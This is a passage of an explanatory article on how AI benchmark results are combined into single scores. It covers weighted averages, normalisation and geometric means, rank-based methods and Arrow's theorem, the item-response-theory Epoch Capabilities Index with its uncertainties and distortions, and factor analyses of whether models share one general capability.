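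A benchmark's influence on the average depends on both its published weight and how far apart the models score. The physics benchmark CritPt v2 has 70 questions, but version 5 leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, Opus 5.5 leads Kimi by 16 points. If both models got all 30 easier questions right, the lead on the full set would be about 9 points (16 × 40/70). Among strong models, removing the easier questions therefore made CritPt about 75% more influential at the same 10% weight.

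### Putting scores on one scale

Most of the benchmarks in the index produce percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, like those in chess, mainly from comparisons between pairs of models' work. Artificial Analysis converts a rating to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000,

and cuts off anything outside that range. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the top rating in the version 5 announcement, 1812, which becomes 0.656, or about 10 of the 15 index points available.

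The choice of 2000 acts as a second weight. Dividing by 2000 means that a lead of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the index. If Artificial Analysis had divided by 1500 instead, the same lead would add a full point. Nothing about office work makes either number more correct. But the range is fixed, and the company freezes each model's rating for the index when it adds the model, so new models don't change the scores of older ones. The company says it may adjust the range as models improve.

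Another common approach is to divide every score by the best score on that benchmark, so the top model on each benchmark gets 1. The comparison between two models then depends on which others are included. Suppose model X scores 90 and 30 on two benchmarks, and model Y scores 70 and 44. With only these two models, Y has the higher average after dividing, 0.89 to 0.84. If model Z is then added with scores of 50 and 80, the best score on the second benchmark rises from 44 to 80, and X moves ahead of Y, 0.69 to 0.66.

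| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Plain mean | Mean relative to best, before Z | Mean relative to best, after Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 30 | 60 | 0.841 | 0.688 |
| Y | 70 | 44 | 57 | 0.889 | 0.664 |
| Z | 50 | 80 | 65 | not yet present | 0.778 |

The plain mean puts X ahead of Y. Dividing each score by the best score on its benchmark, 90 on the first and 44 on the second, before averaging puts Y ahead. Adding a third model, Z, raises the best score on the second benchmark to 80 and puts X back ahead of Y, although the scores of X and Y haven't changed.

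The reversal happens because dividing by the best score changes the weights. X leads by 20 points on the first benchmark and Y leads by 14 on the second, so X wins whenever the first benchmark has more than 14/34, or about 41%, of the weight. The plain mean gives it 50%. Dividing by the best scores, 90 and 44, is equivalent to giving it 44/(90 + 44), or 33%, so Y wins. Adding Z raises the best score on the second benchmark to 80, so the first benchmark's share becomes 80/(90 + 80), or 47%, and X wins again, even though nobody decided that the first benchmark had become more important.

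### The geometric mean

The geometric mean avoids this problem. For two benchmarks, it is the square root of the product of the two scores, so X gets √(90 × 30) ≈ 52.0 and Y gets √(70 × 44) ≈ 55.5. Dividing every model's score on a benchmark by the same number scales all the geometric means by the same factor, so Y stays about 7% ahead of X whether the best score on the second benchmark is 44 or 80.

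This stability has drawbacks. With a geometric mean, a model that scores zero on one benchmark gets zero overall, however well it does on the rest. Small changes in very low scores also have a large effect, because a rise from 1% to 2% counts as much as a rise from 45% to 90%. On Terminal-Bench-Science, where most of the open-weight models tested scored below 10%, a few lucky successes could noticeably change a model's overall rank.

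The geometric mean also needs a meaningful zero, which percentages have but Elo ratings don't. A rating of 1500 is 1.5 times as good as a rating of 1000 if the zero point is 0, but twice as good if the zero point is 500. So the geometric mean can still depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

The geometric mean can even reverse the ranking of X and Y if evaluators count failures instead of successes. X fails 10% and 70% of the time, for a geometric mean of about 26. Y fails 30% and 56% of the time, for a geometric mean of about 41. Fewer failures are better, so X is now ahead. The plain mean doesn't have this problem, because X leads by 3 points whichever way evaluators count. When the scores are percentages of items solved, the plain mean is also the chance that a model solves a random item from a randomly chosen benchmark.

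Choosing the geometric mean also involves a value judgement, that strength in one area shouldn't fully make up for weakness in another. This suits someone who needs one model to do everything adequately, but is less suitable for a company that can use X for one job and Y for the other.

### Using rankings instead of scores

Evaluators can avoid the problem of scale by using only the models' ranking on each task. Stanford's HELM did this with a "win rate", which is how often a model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task. But rankings have a different problem, which economists know from the study of voting.

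In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to AI by treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three tasks and three models, no method based only on rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

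- No single task decides the order of every pair of models regardless of the other tasks.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, and not on any other model.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings.

Win rates break the third condition. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models take nine tasks. Their order is 1, 2, 3 on four tasks, then 2, 3, 1 on three tasks, and 3, 1, 2 on the last two. Models 1 and 2 each win 10 comparisons, so they tie. A fourth model then joins. It comes between models 2 and 3 on the first seven tasks, and last on the other two. Model 1 now has 16 wins and model 2 has 19, so model 2 is ahead, although the original three models' order hasn't changed on any task. (The paper gives model 1 17 wins, but its rankings add up to 16, and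 model 2 leads either way.)

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because averages use the size of each difference as well as the order. X's plain mean is 60 and Y's is 57 whether or not Z exists. But averaging them assumes, as any weighting does, that a point on one benchmark is comparable with a point on another. Zhang and Hardt note that when this assumption fails, a benchmark with widely spread scores can dominate the average, and models can gain more from improving on easy tasks than on hard ones.

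The theorem may also be less restrictive in practice, because real rankings don't come in every possible combination. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) studies this using HELM's results for the 57 subjects of MMLU, with measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length as the "voters". On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote produced no winner. Such loops appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the ranks instead avoids loops, but in 44 subjects, adding another model could reverse the order of two existing ones.

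These problems disappear if the models can be lined up, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that results on each measure are best at one point on the line and get steadily worse on either side. Majority votes between pairs of models then always give a consistent order. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In 1,426 of them (41%), the condition held for all 57 subjects. Evaluators should therefore check whether their data meet the condition before relying on a voting method.

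### Does a more varied suite give a less stable ranking?

Zhang and Hardt also measured how fragile the rankings of existing suites are, including those that average scores. They compared the suites' diversity with their sensitivity. Diversity is how much the models' order differs between tasks, ranging from 0 if the order is always the same to 1 if it looks random. Sensitivity is how much the models' overall ranking can move after a change that doesn't alter their order on any task.

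For suites that average scores, the change was to replace some of a task's correct answers with random ones. The effect was calculated without retesting the models. This change brings the models' scores closer together but keeps their order on that task. An algorithm then searched for the mix of random answers across tasks that would change the overall ranking most. Results for three suites show the pattern. The Open LLM Leaderboard combines six benchmarks that cover subjects such as maths, science and common sense.

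| Suite | Diversity | Pairs of models that swapped order | Largest move by one model, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of pairs of models that swapped order, and 0.77 with the largest move by a single model. The second correlation is lower because of cases like GLUE, where few pairs swapped but one of the 87 models moved about 62 places.

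For suites that use win rates, the researchers took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose inclusion would reorder them. The correlations were lower, at 0.61 and 0.50, possibly because the researchers had to estimate many missing scores. Even so, in more than half of the eleven suites, adding weaker models could move a top model by at least half the length of the top group's ranking.

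These are worst cases, so users should not expect ordinary updates to change rankings this much. The search could randomize 99% of a task's answers, which most people would not consider a trivial change. When at least half of the answers stayed intact, the effects were much smaller, but 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard still swapped and one model moved by 45% of the list. Those are large changes for a ranking that people use to choose models.

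Randomizing a task's answers also has the same effect as lowering its weight. If 99% of the answers are random, every difference between models on that task shrinks to a hundredth of its size, just as if the evaluator had cut the task's weight to a hundredth. So for suites that average scores, the experiment shows that weights matter most when tasks rank models differently. This is partly true by definition, because if every task gave the same order, no choice of weights could change it. The trend line also includes two artificial suites, one of identical tasks and one of random scores, which help to fix its ends.

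The result still matters for anyone who wants a general measure of capability. A suite that repeats one test a hundred times has a perfectly stable ranking but covers almost nothing. Adding different kinds of tasks improves coverage but makes the ranking depend more on the evaluator's opinion of how much each task matters.

### The case for averages

A weighted average makes that opinion visible. Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and many of the scores behind the total, so readers can trace most of the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi to four benchmarks. Readers who disagree with the weights can replace them.

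If one model beats another on every benchmark, it has the higher average under any set of positive weights. The weights matter when models have different strengths, as the leading ones do. In the version 5 announcement, six models each led at least one of the nine benchmarks.

Raschka shows each category's score next to the total. In early November, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge and reasoning, with a total of 26.0. A company that gave knowledge work 70% of the weight and the other categories 10% each would get about 35 from the same results. A laboratory that gave science 70% and the others 10% each would get about 18. Neither has to accept 26 as the model's real level. They can also consider cost, which the index leaves out. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 and Opus 5.5 scored 58, but GPT-6.1 Sol cost about an eighth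 as much per task.

People can also abuse the freedom to choose weights. A company that wants to promote model X over model Y only needs to give the first benchmark more than 41% of the weight, and it can easily invent a reason for that weight afterwards. Buyers can protect themselves by choosing their own weights before seeing the scores.

New weights can't make up for missing tests, however. The Intelligence Index consists mainly of text tasks in English, so a school couldn't find out how well a model teaches in Swahili by changing the weights.

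## How can models that took different tests be placed on one scale?

A weighted average works only if every model takes the same tests. Evaluators rarely run older models on new tests, and they have little reason to run the newest models on tests that have become too easy.

School examiners solved a similar problem long ago. The SAT, a US college entrance exam, has new questions every year, but universities can still compare scores from different years because the examiners estimate how hard each question is and adjust scores accordingly. They use item response theory (IRT), and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to AI models by estimating how hard each benchmark is as a whole.

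### The equation behind the ECI

The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It uses one equation for every model and benchmark:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- score(m, b) is the score that model m should get on benchmark b, from 0 to 1.
- C_m is the capability of model m, which Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI.
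- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as capability.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, because σ(0) = 0.5. A much more capable model should score close to 100%, and a much less capable one close to 0%.

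Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For example, a model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above the difficulty of both. On WeirdML that gives σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37), or 59%, and on ARC-AGI it gives σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97), or 72%. (The rounded slope gives 24% for ARC-AGI in the first row, so Epoch AI presumably used more decimal places.)

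Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models with ECIs near 145 much better, but it stops being useful at a lower ECI. By the same equation, a model with an ECI of 170 should score about 88% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI, where any stronger model would get practically the same score.

In the Intelligence Index, people choose each benchmark's weight, which is the same for every model. In the ECI, a benchmark's influence depends instead on its slope, how noisy its scores are and how close its difficulty is to the model's capability. This removes some arbitrary choices, but a benchmark's influence then reflects how well it separates models along the common scale, which may have little to do with how useful its tasks are. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being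 very good in its own field.

### How do overlapping models link two tests?

Evaluators only see the scores, so they have to estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes together. They can do this because some models have taken several benchmarks. In this invented example, both tests have a slope of 0.1, and the old and new models have no test in common.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
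|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not run |
| Middle | 90% | 20% |
| New | not run | 60% |

Turning the equation around gives the distance between a model and a test:

C − D = ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

The old model scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. The middle model is about 22 points above the easy test and 14 points below the hard one, so the hard test is about 36 points harder than the easy one. The new model is 4 points above the hard test, so it is about 40 points more capable than the old model.

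That estimate depends heavily on the middle model. If its score on the easy test had been 95% instead of 90%, the gap between old and new would have been about 47 points. Raising the old model's score by the same 5 percentage points, from 50% to 55%, would have changed the gap by only 2 points. Scores near 0% or 100% are poor for linking models, because a small error in the score becomes a large error in estimated capability. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, although it then uses all of that model's scores.

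The slopes of real benchmarks are also unknown, so each benchmark needs results from several models of different strengths. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. From these they estimated 253 numbers, about one for every five scores. They used least squares, which finds the values that minimize the total squared difference between predicted and actual scores, and added a small penalty to discourage extreme values.

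### Choosing the zero and the unit

The scores don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Halving every capability and difficulty while doubling every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly describe the same temperatures with different zero points and unit sizes.

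Someone therefore has to fix two numbers to set the scale. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. This gave GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. The ECI instead fixes the scores of two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. After the launch, Epoch AI said it planned to keep those values as it added benchmarks, but its current guidance allows it to revisit them. The ECI has no maximum. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, puts GPT-4 at 122 and the best model so far at 174.

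Gaps between scores can be compared. On the original scale, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 2.16, about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it would still be about halfway if Epoch AI chose different anchors. Ratios of scores are not meaningful, so a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130, just as 30°C is not twice as hot as 15°C.

### How well does one number predict a model's scores?

Ho and colleagues tested the equation with ten-fold cross-validation. They hid a tenth of the scores, fitted the equation to the rest, predicted the hidden scores, and repeated this until every score had been predicted. The predictions explained 86% of the variation in scores. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction was off by about 10 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to predict which of two leading models will do better on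 a particular benchmark.

The 86% also includes some easy predictions, such as that nearly every model does better on school maths than on research maths, which require no knowledge of individual models. A harder test is how well the equation explains differences between models on the same benchmark. On average, it explained 71% of this variation for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% for those with more than 40. These figures are slightly inflated because they compare the curves with the data used to fit them. Some of the errors also followed a pattern, with Claude models often doing better than predicted on programming and worse on a test with images, which suggests that a single number doesn't fully describe a model's capabilities.

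The researchers also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It predicted the hidden scores equally well, explaining 87% of the variation. But the choice of curve changes how much capability a gain in score represents. Going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark requires the same gain in capability as going from 50% to 68% with the S-shaped curve, but only as much as going from 50% to 55% with the straight line. Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale, on which a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Since the data don't clearly favour either curve, that description is partly an assumption.

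### The current index and its margins of error

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the index, up from 41 in an earlier version, and the index now covers 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses scores reported by the models' developers for the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K.

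Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for guessing and for faulty questions. Guessing gets about 25% on a test with four options, so Epoch AI rescales 25% to zero, and a raw score of 70% becomes 60%. Epoch AI also found errors in 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, which left a maximum score of 57%, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%.

If a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different reasoning settings, only the highest counts. This fits the aim of measuring the best a model can do. But results vary by chance, so a model with more results is more likely to have a lucky high score.

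The original method produced a single best estimate for each model. Its error bars showed how far that estimate could move before the overall fit became 5% worse, but they did not directly measure probability. Epoch AI has since adopted a Bayesian method. According to Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

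The Bayesian method starts with a very wide range of possible capabilities and difficulties, then uses the scores to find which combinations are plausible. Its usual output is 4,000 complete sets of values, called draws. A model's ECI is its average over the draws. The 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so if the statistical model is right, the true value has a 90% chance of being inside it. To compare two models, an evaluator can count the share of draws in which the first is ahead of the second. This is more reliable than checking whether their intervals overlap, because errors in a benchmark's estimated difficulty can shift both models' estimates in the same direction.

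The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the expected score, the standard deviation of actual scores around it is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ_b is the benchmark's noise level (and has nothing to do with the function σ). With a σ_b of 0.1, actual scores typically differ from the expected one by 10 percentage points when μ is 50%, 6 points when it is 90%, and 2 points when it is 99%. A noisy benchmark has less influence on the index than a consistent one with the same slope and difficulty.

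Epoch AI rescales every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, which leaves these two models without intervals. Their scores are as uncertain as the other models' scores, but that uncertainty is included in the other models' intervals, which describe positions relative to these two. The intervals also don't account for uncertainty about the equation or the choice of benchmarks. If the ECI had used 59 different benchmarks, a model could easily have scored outside its published interval.

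### What can distort the scale?

Ho and colleagues point out that the method treats each benchmark as one unit, however many questions it has. If someone split MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions into two benchmarks of similar difficulty, MMLU would have twice the weight in the fit, even though no model had answered any new questions. In the Bayesian version, the credible intervals would probably shrink too, because the method would treat the two halves as separate evidence.

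The current list includes some closely related benchmarks: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two versions of OSWorld (a test of computer use), and separate entries for FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4. The related benchmarks differ in difficulty, but a model that is especially good at research maths still gets credit for it twice. If a model has taken both the old and new versions of a FrontierMath benchmark, Epoch AI counts only the new score, which prevents one kind of double counting.

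Very hard benchmarks cause a different problem, because their difficulty is hard to estimate. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 170 and scores 1% on a new test. If the slope is 0.2, the test's difficulty is about 193. If the slope is 0.1, it is about 216. Until some models do reasonably well, the scores give almost no information about which slope is right. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Epoch AI fits all the data together, so when results from better models improve the estimate of a test's difficulty, the ECI of older models can shift slightly too, even if nobody has retested them.

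Differences between harnesses also affect the scale. Epoch AI uses a consistent setup for its own tests, but outside leaderboards often don't use the same harness for every model. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's two results on SWE-bench Pro differ by almost 10 percentage points. That gap is worth almost 5 ECI points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.08, and about 2 on one with a slope of 0.21. The effect on the overall index would be smaller because other benchmarks dilute it, unless the same harness helped the model on many of them.

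The choice of tests affects the score of any model with uneven abilities. A model that performs at 160 in maths and 155 overall would get about 160 if it took only maths tests. The equation assumes that the choice of tests makes no difference, which is true only if a single capability drives performance on all of them. Developers may also publish only their better results. Epoch AI's own tests and the outside leaderboards reduce this bias because they include scores whether or not they look good. They probably reduce it least for early models, since most of the developer-reported benchmarks are old.

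Ho and colleagues looked for signs that companies had trained their models to do well on particular benchmarks. They compared nine benchmarks on which at least one leading company had published results with ten on which none had. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a ninth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences that large, so the result was not statistically significant. However, a test with only 19 benchmarks could miss a moderate effect, and an average over all models is weak evidence about any one company.

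Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, shows that contaminated benchmarks can distort the distances between models even when the ranking barely changes. Zhu used 4,605 benchmark scores to put models on an IRT scale, then estimated that the price of AI at a given level of quality was falling by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Leaving out benchmarks that had been flagged for contamination hardly changed the order of the models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the estimated fall in prices by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original figure. The problem therefore matters mainly to people who use the distances, for example to calculate a price index or a rate of progress.

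### Fitting single questions instead of whole benchmarks

Standard IRT works with individual items. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers item i correctly is

P(correct) = σ(a_i(θ − b_i)),

where θ is the model's ability, b_i is the item's difficulty and a_i is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The equation has the same shape as the ECI's, with items in place of benchmarks.

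This solves the splitting problem, because there are 16,000 questions however someone groups them. It also means that a model's ability is no longer the same as its accuracy. *Position* (2025) points out that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates if they miss questions with different discrimination.

An invented test, for example, has four items of difficulty 0, two with a discrimination of 2 and two with a discrimination of 0.5. Model X gets only the first two right, and model Y gets only the last two right. Both score 50%, but the best-fitting abilities are about +0.86 for X and −0.86 for Y. This difference makes sense if a hidden ability causes the answers, because strong models nearly always get the high-discrimination items right, so failing those items is better evidence of weakness. It makes much less sense to a user who needs all four tasks done, since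 X and Y each do half of them.

Item-level results can also expose faults inside a benchmark. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes using them to check whether items work as intended and whether scores depend on irrelevant features, such as answer format. A related project, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, covered more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. It could predict models' results from 1–3% of the questions, close to what *metabench* found for general benchmarks. It could also help detect when a company had changed a model without announcing it.

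Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because many benchmarks have no public item-level results. An item-level ECI would give more detail, but about far fewer kinds of task, and it could not go as far back in time. Breadth is probably worth more than detail in a general index, though item-level data is much better for judging whether a particular benchmark is good.

### When do the estimates fail?

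Psychologists developed the standard IRT software for tests with many test-takers and relatively few questions, whereas AI benchmarks tend to have many questions and relatively few models. The models' abilities also don't form a neat bell curve, because many models are closely related and cluster together.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied how much this matters. They took realistic abilities and item properties from six widely used benchmarks and generated artificial answers from three common IRT models. Because they had created the data, they knew the right values and could check how well four estimation methods recovered them. They did this under 18,000 sets of conditions. The four methods were:

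- marginal maximum likelihood, the classical approach, which assumes a distribution of abilities and averages over it
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible sets of values
- variational inference, a faster approximation to the same kind of result
- a pair of linked neural networks, the approach that *Lost in Benchmarks?* proposed for AI benchmarks

The classical methods became infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster ones could handle the size, but gave unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the distribution of abilities was far from a bell curve. So an evaluator with thousands of questions and a few dozen models may have no method that is both feasible and reliable.

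The ECI avoids some of these conditions. It covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, so the test-takers outnumber the tests, and it doesn't assume a bell curve of abilities. It also uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which is feasible at that size. But Jiang and colleagues simulated individual answers, whereas the ECI uses benchmark averages and is missing most of the results, so their study doesn't show that the ECI is accurate. Simulating benchmark averages with the ECI's pattern of gaps would be a useful check.

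In AI 800-3, the US standards agency NIST recommends a generalized linear mixed model, a close relative of the simplest kind of IRT. This method treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much their difficulty varies. The report distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on similar questions. NIST tried the method on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks. NIST's summary, *New Report*, shows that for GPQA Diamond the method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods, with narrower margins of error.

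The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, and NIST mainly advises evaluators to state which statistical model they use and what it assumes, so that readers can check whether those assumptions are reasonable. The analysis may also reveal unexpected features of the test. On GPQA Diamond, question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for AI models. In BIG-Bench Hard, AI models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles, but the average scores don't show that the models were more consistent on repeated attempts at the same table problem than at the same logic puzzle.

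### The Artificial Analysis Progress Index

Artificial Analysis launched its Progress Index alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index, to track capability on one continuous scale. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an IRT estimate of general capability across the company's own evaluations. Like the ECI, such an estimate relies on models that have taken both old and new tests. If every model does badly on a new, harder test, the method can attribute the low scores to the test's difficulty, so the models don't appear to have got worse.

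The main advantage over the ECI is more comparable data. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a policy of testing all models under identical conditions, with consistent prompts, settings and scoring rules. This avoids much of the problem with mixed harnesses. But one company's choices about prompts and tools affect every result, and the ECI draws on a wider range of sources.

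Artificial Analysis also uses the Progress Index to track the price of reaching a given level of capability. This comparison is most reliable when the level is that of a particular model, such as GPT-5. The group of models that match or beat GPT-5 depends only on the ranking, which Zhu found to be stable, and not on the distances between models.

A few months before the launch, the blogger datamager built a similar scale from Artificial Analysis's published scores, with OpenAI's o1 fixed at 1200. GPT-4 Turbo scored 530, GPT-5 scored 1571 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1900. Unlike Epoch AI, datamager freezes each model's score once it is published, so adding benchmarks doesn't change old scores. This makes the history easier to follow, but it doesn't show that the scores are accurate. If early data gave a model too high a score, freezing keeps the error and passes it on to every later model compared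 with it. Epoch AI's approach can correct such errors, but it occasionally changes scores that people have already quoted.

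## Do benchmark scores measure one general capability or several?

A single scale like the ECI makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, and on the whole they do. Epoch AI compared how the benchmarks in its database rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI's methods note swaps these two figures, but they are close either way. A model's rank on a maths benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a coding benchmark almost as well as its rank on another maths benchmark.

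The figure has weaknesses. Some pairs of benchmarks share only five models, and a wide range of release dates raises correlations. One set of results in the database runs from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the second above the first. But Zhu found an even higher average correlation, 0.79, among twelve benchmarks that one company had run on the same 96 model configurations, and every pair was positively correlated.

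Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a general factor contributed to performance on all the tests. Factor analysis grew out of his work.

### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis assumes that a model's score on each benchmark is a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus an error that belongs to that benchmark alone:

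score on benchmark i = λ_i1 f_1 + λ_i2 f_2 + … + e_i

- f_1, f_2 and so on are the model's levels on the factors.
- λ_i1, λ_i2 and so on are the benchmark's loadings, which show how strongly it depends on each factor.
- e_i covers everything peculiar to the benchmark, such as its wording, its answer format and luck.

If there is only one factor and the scores are standardized, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings. Suppose science, programming and maths benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Science and programming should then correlate at 0.72, science and maths at 0.63, and programming and maths at 0.56. In practice, analysts start with the correlations and use them to calculate the loadings. Here, they would calculate the loading for science as √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56) = 0.9.

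With three benchmarks, this calculation usually gives an answer whatever the data, so a good fit isn't evidence that one factor is enough. Adding a fourth benchmark makes that testable. If a set of image questions has a loading of 0.6, it should correlate at 0.54 with science, 0.48 with programming and 0.42 with maths. If its correlation with maths is actually 0.70, one factor can't account for all the results, and the analyst needs a second factor shared by maths and the image questions.

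Some studies instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. Kearns points out that because this method has no separate error term, it treats a benchmark's quirks, such as an awkwardly phrased prompt, as part of the models' capabilities.

### Why the number of factors is partly a choice

Real data never fit perfectly, and each extra factor improves the fit a little, so analysts need a rule for when to stop adding factors. Most rules use eigenvalues, which measure how much variation each successive component captures. The unit is the variation in one benchmark, so the eigenvalues for twelve benchmarks add up to 12. Zhu applied four rules to the same data.

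| Rule | When it keeps a factor | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser rule | The eigenvalue is above 1 | 1 |
| Parallel analysis | The eigenvalue is higher than 95% of those from random data of the same size | 1 |
| Scree test | The factor comes before the point where the eigenvalues level off | 1 |
| Bayesian information criterion | The better fit outweighs a penalty for complexity | 4 |

The largest eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was 0.91, well below the 1.57 that parallel analysis required. However, the eigenvalues of the eleven components after the first summed to only 2.47, so the second component would have needed almost two-thirds of that total to pass. This makes parallel analysis a very demanding test when the first component is this strong.

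The answer also depends on the benchmarks and models. Kearns, too, used parallel analysis and kept five factors from data on 19 tasks and thousands of models. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors in results from 60 models on 44 benchmarks, using the Kaiser rule and a threshold for the total variation explained.

After choosing the number of factors, analysts still have to choose how to describe them, because one strong factor with several weak ones can fit the scores exactly as well as several factors of similar strength. Zhu allowed the factors to correlate, because forcing them to be independent can spread a general factor across them. A finding that one factor explains 70% of the shared variation therefore depends on the method as well as the models.

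### The first studies disagreed

In 2023 Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 language models on Stanford's HELM benchmark suite. As Kearns describes, they found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The factors were correlated with one another, and comprehension had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The factor model fit the data poorly by the usual standards of social science, which the researchers attributed to the small sample.

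Ilić and Gignac (2024) used far more data, starting with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and removing near-duplicates to leave 591. They first tried to group the tests by abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. The analysis that fit had a general factor behind every test, with an average loading of 0.81, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor explained about 66% of the variation in scores.

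These results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies used different models, tests and methods. The *ADELE technical blog* describes the conflict as a sign of a deeper problem. Factor analysis can reveal the structure of abilities only if the tests cover most of the relevant ones. Psychologists took decades to achieve that coverage for people. AI may need a different range of tests from people, just as children need a different range from adults.

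### A second dimension that looks like Claude

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what remains in the data behind the ECI after removing general capability. It used benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first principal component captured about half the variation and gave every benchmark a positive weight.

The next component only just exceeded what random data would produce. It had positive weights for tasks in which a model uses a computer or works through many steps, and negative weights for video, visual puzzles and very hard maths. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. This fits the pattern that Ho and colleagues found in the errors of the original ECI equation.

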